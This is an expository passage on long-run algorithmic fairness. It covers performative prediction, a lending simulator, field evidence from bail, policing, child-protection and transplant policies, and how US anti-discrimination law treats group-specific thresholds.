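A stable model can be far from the model with the lowest error. Suppose a lender predicts a default rate θ for a group and charges more interest when θ is higher, which causes more defaults. The actual default rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ. If the lender starts by predicting 50%, it sees 35% default. It retrains and predicts 35%, sees 27.5%, and eventually settles at 20%, where the prediction matches the actual rate and retraining no longer changes it. But the average squared error is 0.10 + 0.30θ, which is lowest when θ is zero. A lender that predicted no defaults would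 charge less and see only 10% default, and its error would be 0.10 instead of 0.16. At the stable point, the higher interest causes half of the defaults, but the lender can't tell this from its data.

The employers in Coate and Loury's model were in a similar position. Their distrust of group A was self-confirming and therefore stable, but the outcome was worse for employers as well as for workers. In the numerical example, employers gained 0.44 per member of group A and 0.55 per member of group B.

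*Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that retraining reaches a stable model when the loss function is well behaved and the population does not react too strongly. It also proves that such a model can be close to optimal. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the search for stable models to neural networks. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any model. The case for stability is mostly practical. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stability is easier to certify than optimality, and the main methods require only retraining. Neither stability nor optimality takes fairness into account, so a model with the lowest possible error could still leave one group far behind.

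### The Eutopia simulator

Palit and colleagues used a simulator called Eutopia for the lending experiments described earlier. Real credit data usually come from a single approval rule, so they don't show how applicants would respond to a different one.

The simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose characteristics are based on a public data set about income. Their wealth starts between $10,000 and $200,000, and the men's average is $13,200 higher than the women's. Each person asks for a loan of about $30,000 and has a fixed chance of default between 5% and 25%, which the lender can't see. A repaid loan earns the lender 18% of its value and raises the borrower's wealth by 17% of its value. A default costs the lender the whole loan. The borrower's wealth doesn't change after a default or a refusal. A group applies more often when it is wealthier than average and when the lender has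 recently approved its members.

The lender learns a policy that maximises profit minus a penalty for unfairness, using a method that accounts for how the population will respond. The lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each and then operated for 3,000 more. Palit and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and the table shows the averages and standard deviations in thousands of dollars. The gains in wealth are calculated from the final gaps and the reported ratios of men's growth to women's.

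| Lender's goal | Final gap in average wealth | Average gain (men / women) | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and equal wealth, fixed penalty | 46.5 ± 82.1 | 770 / 740 | 4.9 ± 0.6 |
| Profit and equal wealth, adjustable penalty | 71.9 ± 298.0 | 1,050 / 990 | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 ± 332 | 1,430 / 360 | 7.4 ± 0.4 |
| Profit only | 1,181 ± 110 | 1,490 / 320 | 7.5 ± 0.2 |

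Equal opportunity did barely better than maximizing profit alone. Under that rule, the lender approved 65% of applications from each group, but men applied about four times as often because they were wealthier. With the equal-wealth goal and a fixed penalty, it approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's, and the two groups applied about equally often. An auditor who compared only overall approval rates would miss the gap in applications under equal opportunity.

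The equal-wealth goal more than doubled women's gain compared with pursuing profit alone, but it halved men's gain and reduced the average gain by about a sixth. Judged by women's wealth alone, another version of the lender did better. It rewarded gains by whichever group was poorer, came to approve nearly everyone, and left women 3,082 ahead of men.

The gap of 46.5 is an average over runs that vary widely. Results within one standard deviation range from women being 36 ahead to men being 129 ahead, and gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. With the adjustable penalty, the average gap rises from 72 to 252 if one averages the size of the gap in each run, regardless of who is ahead. The gap of 46.5 is also larger than the starting gap of 13.2, although it is a smaller share of people's wealth.

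The profit comparison is also flawed, because the equal-wealth lender earned its 4.9 million with a fixed penalty, while the equal-opportunity lender's penalty adjusted during the run. With the same adjustable method, the equal-wealth lender earned 1.3 million. It is also unclear whether the lender needs to model how people respond. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, was given the equal-wealth goal and ended with a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.3 million, which is better on both measures. Another standard algorithm did far worse, with a gap of 745.

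The biggest limitation is still that a default costs the borrower nothing, which favours wide lending. A moderate cost would change little, because no borrower in the simulator is very risky. Lending would hurt the riskiest borrowers on average only if a default cost them more than about half the value of the loan, which is three times what they gain by repaying. Many borrowers in the earlier outcome-curve example were much riskier. Eutopia also gives men and women the same distribution of default risk, so the lender can equalise their wealth without taking on riskier borrowers. Its results are no evidence that an equal-wealth goal would be safe where defaults do serious harm or risks differ between groups.

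### What fairness costs in one round and in many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much profit a lender must give up to keep the gap in average scores within a limit. They define the price of fairness as the worst case of

1 − (highest profit within the limit) / (highest profit without it)

They prove that in a single round the share of profit lost can approach 100% as the limit tightens, even if the two groups are almost identical. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and all of them are sure to default except ten people (1%) in group A, who are sure to repay. Suppose also that the gap in average scores must not grow. Lending to the ten would raise group A's average, and no loan can raise group B's. With the figures used earlier (a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting), the lender could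 cancel the increase by also lending to five people in group A who will default. But if each default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the five defaults would cost the lender twice what the ten repaid loans earn. It therefore lends to nobody and gives up all its profit.

Over many rounds, the lender can instead treat early losses as an investment by lending to everyone whose score should rise on average, even those it expects to lose money on at first. Their scores climb towards the maximum in both groups, and the lender then profits from all of them. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price of fairness becomes small after enough rounds if the lender can absorb the initial losses and the fairness limit allows for people who never get loans.

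The proof is of limited use for lending because it assumes that everyone the lender invests in has at most a 1/N chance of failure, where N is a large constant. If N is 10, all of these people have at least a 90% chance of repaying. The lender in the example breaks even at 80%, so it would want to lend to them anyway. In another version of the model, the lender makes several loans to each person before updating their score, and the price falls to zero. That version assumes that borrowing raises a person's expected score from any starting point.

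Their simulation is more persuasive than the proof because it does not satisfy all of the proof's assumptions. It followed a million people with artificial scores for 100 rounds. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two that limited the gap in every round. This fits Valdrighi and colleagues' finding that a lender can profit later from borrowers it would normally refuse, but this result too depends on loans improving people's scores.

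De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue similarly in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that online platforms should balance fairness and engagement over a period instead of enforcing fairness in every recommendation, partly because creators who get no attention may leave. In their simulation of 100 users, adding random variety to recommendations reduced both polarisation and engagement. This is weak evidence against their argument, since they assumed that people engage only with content they agree with.

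### When the assumed dynamics are wrong

In the example with high and low scores, suppose the designer believes that 20% of group A's low scorers will rise to a high score after a loan, but only 10% do. The policy meant to equalise the groups then leaves 50% of group A with high scores, compared with 67% of group B. The bank also earns nothing from group A, where it expected a profit of 0.17 per person per round. It already lends to everyone in group A, so it can't close the gap by lending more.

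A mistake about the direction of an effect would be worse, because in Zhang and colleagues' model that direction determines whether a fairness rule tends to narrow or widen a gap. The strength of an effect also matters. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response, the average gap under the equal-wealth goal with an adjustable penalty rose from 252 to about 1,200, and the gap stayed under control in only some runs.

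Better data would help, but Rateike and colleagues note that few data sets for fairness research follow people over time. Experts can supply the missing probabilities, though this risks confirmation bias, since a designer who expects loans to help may build that expectation into the model. The dynamics can also change during a recession or after a new law, and the lender would then need a new policy.

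Palit and colleagues argue that simulation is necessary because testing harmful rules live would mean using them on real people. That is a good reason to simulate before deploying anything, and a rule that fails under generous assumptions should probably be rejected. But if a simulator's designers chose the effects of each decision, a good result justifies at most a small trial. Palit and colleagues themselves describe Eutopia as a test-bed, not a universal recipe.

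A trial can test the assumptions long before the final outcome is known. If the bank in the example lends to 500 low scorers in group A, about 100 should have high scores in the next round. If only 50 do, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the bank knows after one round that its forecast for the tenth is wrong. Detecting slower effects, such as people losing the motivation to apply, would take a longer trial that also followed people who did not get loans.

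## What deployed systems and past policies have done to disparities

Researchers have measured what happened when courts, police forces and child-protection agencies began using particular algorithms. Most of these studies cover about two years or less, so the best evidence on slow effects comes from older policies that involved no software.

### The comparison a long-run test needs

An algorithm's effect on a disparity is the gap with the algorithm minus the gap there would have been without it, for the same people over the same period. Nobody can observe both gaps. Suppose the difference between Black and white detention rates falls from 12 percentage points to 9 in the three years after a court adopts a risk score, while it falls from 12 points to 7 in similar courts that have no score. The score probably left the gap 2 points wider than it would otherwise have been.

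Researchers can estimate the missing figure in several ways. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which cases the algorithm is used for, and the remaining cases show what would have happened without it. If places adopt an algorithm at different times, researchers can compare early adopters with places that have not yet adopted it, provided that outcomes in both would otherwise have changed in similar ways. If an institution treats people differently above and below a cut-off score, researchers can compare people just on either side, who are nearly alike except in how the institution treats them. This last method can give convincing results for people near the cut-off, but it reveals little about anyone else.

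### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version that took effect in March 2011. It had 12 questions and assigned points for the answers, such as 7 for having another case pending and 2 for prior misdemeanour convictions. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges learned the risk level but not the score.

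In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of cases involved such defendants, and in the months before the law judges had waived money bail for only 32% of them. The law did not change the risk predictions and made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used high-risk defendants as a comparison group. Relative to them, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, from a starting rate of 31%. A later version (Albright, 2025) also used the cut-off between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. Part of that gap came from the change of label from high to moderate risk, and the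 gap was already 6.5 points before the law. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. This figure could be as low as 4.6, because some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them.

The recommendation was the same for everyone with a given score, but it made white defendants 17.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail and Black defendants only 9.4 points more likely. Before the law, the two groups had avoided money bail at almost equal rates, 31% and 30%. If judges had followed every recommendation, a gap of 3.3 points would have opened because Black defendants had higher scores on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

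Black defendants were more likely to avoid money bail than before, so the law succeeded by that measure, but it failed if judged by the racial gap.

Most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 percentage points less. Albright suspects that these judges felt more exposed to criticism if a released defendant committed a crime. Differences between rural and urban counties might also explain part of the pattern, since the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts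 for them.

These figures measure bail decisions, not whether defendants were in jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the tool, but it rose by only 4. Many defendants who avoided money bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway, so the law saved them money without changing whether they were in jail. Stevenson's longer study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that even the change in bail-setting faded as judges returned to their old habits.

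A risk score can also narrow the gap in pretrial detention between poor and other defendants. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after a court adopted a risk score. Fewer defendants stayed in jail before trial after the change, and the drop seems to have been mainly among poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not rise, though non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly. Because the comparison centres on the adoption date, it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

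### What detention does later

To judge a bail algorithm by its long-run effects, researchers also need to know how detention changes a defendant's life. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Defendants were assigned to bail judges almost at random, and some judges were much stricter than others, so the researchers could compare similar people who differed mainly in which judge they faced. Among defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain, release lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer pleaded guilty. It raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by 9.4 percentage points. Detention had no clear net effect on future crime.

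A rough calculation applies this to Kentucky, where the recommendation's effect was about 8 points larger for white defendants. If all of those decisions had freed someone who would otherwise have stayed in jail, the employment gap among defendants would have widened by about 0.75 points (8% of 9.4). If only about a quarter did, as the two Kentucky estimates of 4 and 15 points suggest, the gap would have widened by about 0.2 points.

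The calculation applies an effect estimated in two cities to another state, and it assumes that release helps Black and white defendants equally. It also leaves out losses to defendants' families, which Huq's test would count. Still, it gives a rough idea of how large an effect a long-run study of a bail algorithm would have to detect.

### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department tested forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars in three of its divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came, at random, from either a crime analyst or the algorithm that Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's drug records, and the officers didn't know which.

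Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests were about the same on both kinds of day, though officers made roughly twice as many inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts'.

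Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. In two divisions, arrests per crime were about the same under both methods, and in the third they were lower under the algorithm (8.5% against 14.9%). This comparison is a reasonable check on whether officers became quicker to arrest people. But Huq counts the harm of each arrest regardless of the local crime rate, so for his purposes the arrests should be weighed against the crimes the patrols prevented. Reported crime fell by 7.4% at average patrol levels under the algorithm and by 3.5% under the analysts, a difference too uncertain to attribute to the algorithm.

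The trial is strong evidence only about how the algorithm compared with analysts who were also choosing places to patrol, so it does not show whether either method was fair to begin with. Arrests also made up only 1.6% of the department's roughly 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public, and nobody recorded whether stops and searches changed. PredPol's founders did this research themselves, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm from AI.

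The design also can't test long-run effects. The lottery switched methods from day to day in the same streets, and the algorithm and the analysts both worked from the same growing set of crime records. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted those records, they would have distorted the analysts' maps too, and the comparison would have missed it. Detecting a feedback loop would require assigning whole districts to one method for months or years.

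### Child protection in Colorado

The trial that comes closest to Huq's test was at a child-protection agency in Colorado. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five workers decides whether to investigate the family. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and frightening, and Black families in the United States are investigated more often. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at 20. Its model did not use race and relied mainly on the family's history with the agency.

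Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose the households whose scores the team could see. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. They measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could not distort the way police patrols distort crime records.

Children whose scores the team could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. On its own, that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and earlier versions of the paper reported 29%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The agency investigated about as many families as before but was better at choosing which ones to investigate.

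The results on disparities are encouraging but much less certain. When teams lacked the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others. With the score, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, though none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together because of a software error. If all effects between a 200% reduction and a 200% increase are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the data mostly rule out wider gaps by ethnicity, sex and income, but the evidence is weaker for race.

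The difference in investigations was larger. Among children with below-average risk scores, Black children were 60 points more likely than others to be investigated when the team had no score. When the team had a score, the rates were similar, and Grimon and Mills found no sign of extra harm to the Black children whom the agency did not investigate.

This is the kind of evidence Huq wants, because it measures both a burden and a benefit by race. But only 170 of the children were Black. If harm varies as much among Black children as among others, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a racial difference in the tool's effect only if the difference were at least about 0.44 standard deviations. That is nearly nine times the average effect in the trial, and the real minimum would be higher because siblings shared an assignment. Some of the groups behind the 60-point result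 had only about 23 children. The trial provides good evidence that the tool helped children overall, but only weak evidence that it helped Black children more.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors with access to the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. These conclusions are similar to those of the first trial, which strengthens the evidence, but neither trial can show how the children will fare as adults.

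### How discretion changes the effect

In Colorado, teams investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low scores, with or without the tool. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the caller had just reported, which the algorithm did not have access to. They estimate that forcing workers to investigate every high-scoring child would have done less good and led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. This estimate comes from a simulation because no agency could legally have let the algorithm decide alone.

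Human discretion seems to have narrowed disparities in Colorado, but it widened them in Kentucky. An auditor who examined only the software would have wrongly predicted a 3.3-point gap in Kentucky and more surveillance of poor families in Colorado than occurred.

Blame is one reason people follow or depart from an algorithm. A judge who releases a defendant without money bail can end up in the news if the defendant commits a crime, while a judge who detains a harmless person will probably never find out. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendation shifted some of this blame to the legislature. The best evidence comes from misdemeanour defendants with a score of zero. Judges could already see that these defendants posed little risk, so the recommendation added no information about them. Yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 points, from 66%. Albright also cites a study of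 US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the agency removed the option of recommending release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time.

The pressure on judges also varies over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual decisions, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. If high-risk defendants are disproportionately Black, the same software could produce a wider racial gap in detention just before an election than after it, so a short evaluation needs to account for its timing.

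### Hiring and kidney transplants

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening algorithm that explored by giving extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain. They tested it on past applications to a large American company rather than deploying it. It would have selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters did, and a higher share of those selected would have been hired. A conventional algorithm also raised that share but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

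The company never used either algorithm to choose whom to interview, so the researchers had to estimate how applicants it didn't interview would have done. They also measured quality by whether the company chose to hire an applicant. The test is better evidence for exploration than a simulation with invented workers, but it doesn't show how the people hired would have performed or whether more people from underrepresented groups would later have applied.

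Institutions rarely try to undo the past effects of a formula, but one did in kidney care. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and the formulas they commonly used raised the estimate for Black patients, by 16% in one popular version. American patients could start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate fell to 20 or they began dialysis. The 16% adjustment turned an estimate of 18 into 20.9, which was too high for a Black patient to qualify without dialysis.

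In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula that does not use race. The national transplant network then banned race-based formulas for deciding when waiting time begins, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients who should have qualified earlier. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that hospitals had credited more than 14,300 Black patients with an average of two more years of waiting time, and that over 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

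These figures measure how many people the correction reached, not how far it narrowed the racial gap in transplants. Some of the 2,800 would have received a kidney anyway. In 2021, the network had also changed how it distributes kidneys between regions, which could have affected the gap. The correction came too late for patients who had died or had never joined the waiting list. Even so, it went further than any decision-time criterion requires, since using a fair formula from then on would have satisfied those criteria.

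### Policies old enough to have long-run effects

In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps that graded urban neighbourhoods by lending risk, somewhat like a crude risk score for places. It marked the lowest-graded areas in red, and many Black families lived there. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) used census data to follow neighbourhoods on either side of the boundaries for decades.

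The agency often drew its lines where neighbourhoods already differed, so simply comparing the two sides of a line would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared these boundaries with places where similar differences existed but the agency had drawn no line. They concluded that lower grades reduced home ownership and house values and increased segregation. The gaps grew until about 1970 or 1980, then began to shrink. The researchers also compared cities just above and just below the population threshold for drawing maps, and reached broadly similar conclusions.

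Economic historians, including Price Fishback, have questioned how much the maps themselves mattered, since the Federal Housing Administration had its own discriminatory lending rules. The effects of the maps and the rules are hard to separate because both favoured many of the same areas. It seems fairly certain, though, that gaps in credit can keep widening for a generation, so an evaluator who measured these neighbourhoods after five years would have missed most of the harm.

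A benefit can also outlast the policy that produced it. US federal contractors have had to take steps to recruit minority workers. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Conrad Miller (2017) compared workplaces that came under these rules at different times. Five years after the rules first applied to a workplace, the Black share of its employees was 0.8 percentage points higher on average. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller thinks this is partly because employers had invested in better ways of screening applicants and had no reason to abandon them.

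This supports the theory that a temporary rule can have permanent effects, though the mechanism differs from the improving reputations in Hu and Chen's model. An evaluator who compared current contractors with former ones might find similar shares of Black workers in both and conclude that the rules did nothing, even though they had changed both groups. However, Miller measured the make-up of individual workplaces. If some of the additional Black workers left other employers to join contractors, the effect on Black employment as a whole would be smaller.

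### Why so few studies reach the long run

| Case | What researchers compared between groups | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail recommendations | Bail decisions | About two years of decisions, with no later outcomes |
| Los Angeles patrols | Arrests | Same day, during a trial of 14 months |
| Colorado child protection | Investigations and hospital visits | Up to about 20 months |
| Northampton child protection | Decisions and later outcomes | A trial of 14 months |
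| Redlining maps | Home ownership, house values and segregation | Several decades |
| Federal contractor rules | Black share of employees | Five years and longer |

None of the studies of deployed algorithms tracks racial disparities in people's later lives for long enough to apply a long-run test. The two child-protection trials come closest, but they end before most of the children have grown up. Stevenson followed Kentucky's courts for several years, but she measured release, missed court dates and pretrial crime rather than work, health or family life.

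Part of the difficulty is sample size. Suppose a bail tool widened the employment gap among defendants by three-quarters of a percentage point, the larger of the two Kentucky estimates, and that about 40% of defendants have jobs. A trial with equal numbers of Black and white defendants would need more than 500,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Albright's study had 142,089 cases, 22,662 of them involving Black defendants. A study could easily miss a real effect of this size, so a finding of "no significant effect on disparities" is weak reassurance unless the researchers also report how large an effect they could have ruled out.

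Algorithms also tend to be introduced alongside other changes. Kentucky's 2011 law altered arrest practices as well as bail recommendations, so Albright had to separate the effects of the two. Comparing high-risk with low-risk defendants would help less over a longer period, because later changes could affect the two groups differently.

A trial that assigns individual defendants to an algorithm can measure what happens to them, but it can miss spillovers. If detention changes how a whole neighbourhood sees the police, it also affects people in the comparison group. To capture such effects, researchers would have to assign whole counties. In Kentucky, this would leave few useful comparisons by race, because most counties have very few Black defendants.

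Finally, institutions rarely keep a comparison group once they think a tool works. In Colorado, the agency made the score available for all children after 17 months. Withholding a helpful tool could leave children in danger, but researchers could still compare children first reported during the trial whose scores the team could see at the time with those whose scores it couldn't. They could follow both groups for decades through school, tax and court records, much as Dobbie and colleagues used tax records to find out who had a job years after a bail hearing. This would measure the effect of getting the tool earlier, which would shrink as agencies used the tool for later reports about the same children. An agency that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once could plan for such a study at little extra cost by choosing at random which offices get it first and keeping the records needed to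 trace people later.

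## What anti-discrimination law asks, and what it would allow

Good evidence about an algorithm's long-run effects wouldn't settle what a court or a bank may lawfully do about them. Many of the remedies described so far set a separate threshold for each group. American law restricts decisions that take a person's race into account far more than neutral rules that leave one race worse off, so the most direct remedy for a legal disparity can be illegal.

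### Intent and racial classification

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution applies to police forces, courts and other public bodies, while statutes cover most private employers and lenders. Judges applying the clause ask whether officials meant to disadvantage a racial group and whether they sorted people by race.

The leading case on intent is *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a written test for police recruits that Black applicants failed more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held that unequal results don't violate the clause without a discriminatory purpose. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, it defined that purpose narrowly. Officials must have chosen a policy at least partly "because of" the harm it would do to a group, not merely "in spite of" harm they foresaw. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court rejected a challenge to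 Georgia's death penalty because statistical evidence of racial disparities across the state did not prove a discriminatory purpose.

The rule on classification is much stricter. When a government treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny: the government must have a compelling reason and use race no more than that reason requires. A statistical justification doesn't exempt the government from this test. California used to separate newly arrived prisoners by race for up to 60 days to prevent gang violence, and in 2005 the Supreme Court held that strict scrutiny applied.

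Defenders of the intent rule point out that almost every law affects racial groups unequally, because the groups differ in income, age and where they live. Justice Lewis Powell warned in *McCleskey* that accepting the statistical argument would call into question the principles of the whole criminal justice system. Without the rule, judges would have to decide which disparities in taxes, schools and sentences were tolerable, choices that voters normally leave to legislatures.

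Justice Clarence Thomas has defended the classification rule by arguing that the government must treat citizens as individuals, not as members of racial groups. The Court has also said that official racial categories can feed private prejudice. Thomas's argument is a serious objection to Huq's two thresholds. Under them, a court can jail a white defendant and release a Black defendant with the same risk because detention does more harm to Black families on average, even if the white defendant has three children who depend on him and the Black defendant has none.

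### Why Huq thinks the doctrine misses algorithms

Huq argues that both questions concern things that matter little in an algorithm. Software has no animus, though its designer might. A designer could hide that animus by choosing data or inputs that disadvantage one group, but Huq thinks this is rare and that a plaintiff could hardly ever prove it.

A more likely problem is that a city adopts biased police records in good faith. Thousands of officers made those records over many years, and courts have no method for combining their motives into a single intent. Courts also haven't decided whether the bad motives behind data can be attributed to a new system that uses it. Huq finds a discouraging parallel in the law on searches, where the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from an arrest based on another police force's mistake about a warrant. A city could also say that it used the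 records in spite of their flaws because it had nothing better, and under *Feeney* that defense would probably succeed.

Huq objects to the classification rule because removing race from an algorithm may achieve nothing, as the software can pick up the same pattern from facts that correlate with race. Removing it can also make predictions worse. In one of his examples, police stop everyone who wears a certain baseball cap. Of the 100 people who wear it, 75 are white and all carry drugs, while 25 are Black and none do. A colour-blind rule stops 25 innocent Black people whom a rule that used race would not stop. He also cites a 2009 study of probation and parole in which leaving race out cut the accuracy of predictions by about seven percentage points.

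The cap example suits his argument because adding race helps the Black people in it, but adding race can just as easily hurt Black defendants if past data show that they were arrested or missed court dates more often than others with otherwise similar records. Even if adding race made the scores much more accurate, anyone worried about racial stratification would need to know whether it raised or lowered Black defendants' scores before supporting its use.

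Huq thinks existing law could allow race as an input. Courts let police act on a witness's description of a suspect even when it mentions race, and he compares the two because both rest on facts about past crimes. But a witness describes the person who committed a particular crime, whereas a risk score that uses race is based partly on what other people of the defendant's race have done. Huq also suggests that a secret algorithm spreads racial stereotypes less because the public can't see how it uses race. That may be true, but the secrecy would also stop defendants from finding out why they were in jail.

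Some lawyers would broaden the intent rule rather than replace it. *Beyond Intent*, a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the Supreme Court already relies heavily on effects in some cases. If a racial group is badly underrepresented on juries and officials could easily abuse the selection procedure, the Court presumes discrimination and the state must explain itself. The note proposes treating risk scores in sentencing the same way, which would put the burden on the party with access to the software. However, it concedes that states can usually give a race-neutral reason in jury cases, and "the tool predicts reoffending" would be an easy one to give.

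A court has already accepted that reason in a related setting. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS, partly because the software took his sex into account. The state's supreme court upheld the use of COMPAS, agreeing that including sex made the predictions more accurate.

The law professor Mario Barnes makes a more demanding proposal in his alternative version of the *McCleskey* judgment. *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, applies it to risk scores. A history of official discrimination and a proven present disparity would together create a presumption of intent, and the state would then have to survive strict scrutiny. Most jurisdictions would probably fail. The review accepts that this would mainly push them towards more accurate algorithms, which, as Eidelson argues, can still preserve racial stratification.

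### How disparate impact law works

Statutes go further than the Constitution in some areas. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its results. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, traces the theory to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded many Black workers and did not measure their ability to do the job. Congress wrote the theory into employment law in 1991, and courts and regulators have also applied it to housing and credit.

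Suppose an employer's screening software selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. A claim proceeds in three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Federal guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of one. Here the ratio is 30/50, or 60%.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for example because the software predicts who will perform well.
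3. The applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparity. If another program picks equally good workers but selects 42% of Black applicants, the employer loses if it refuses to switch.

The first step of disparate impact analysis is close to demographic parity with some tolerance built in, as Huq notes. The rest of the procedure is quite different, because the law allows a gap in selection rates that the employer can justify, whereas any gap violates parity.

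The four-fifths guideline also works poorly for burdens such as detention. If a court detains 10% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants, it detains Black defendants at twice the rate. But it releases 90% of Black defendants and 95% of white defendants, and 90/95 is well above four-fifths. An evaluator could report either a twofold disparity or a ratio that meets the guideline, depending on whether they compare detention rates or release rates.

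Disparate impact law and a long-run test are both based on results, and neither requires a bad motive, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier lending example, the bank that followed demographic parity would have no disparity in approvals to defend, even though it lowered the disadvantaged group's average credit score. The profit-maximising bank raised that score but would have to justify a very large disparity.

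The law and Huq's test also differ in which benefits matter. An employer can justify a disparity by its own needs, whereas Huq requires only that the burdened group gain enough to make up for its losses. A detention policy that protected mostly white neighbourhoods might satisfy a business-necessity defence, or its equivalent for public bodies, but fail Huq's test.

Huq wonders whether courts could reshape disparate impact law, at least for government action, to bring it closer to his principle. The search for alternatives seems the best place to do this. If two programs select equally good workers this year, evidence that one leads more Black applicants to train and apply next year would be a good reason to prefer it. Courts would have to accept forecasts of such effects, though, and forecasts in this field depend heavily on their assumptions.

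### Why separate thresholds are in legal trouble

Separate thresholds for each group are the standard technical remedy. Hardt and colleagues use them to equalise true positive rates, Liu and colleagues' parity lender needs them when groups have different scores, and Huq wants them for lesser crimes. In each case, two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race, which lawyers call disparate treatment.

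The Civil Rights Act of 1991 confirmed disparate impact claims, and it also explicitly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-off scores by race. Employers thus face liability if a test has an unjustified disparate impact, but can't respond by setting a separate pass mark for each group. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars racial discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, so a bank that openly used different thresholds by race would face a similar problem.

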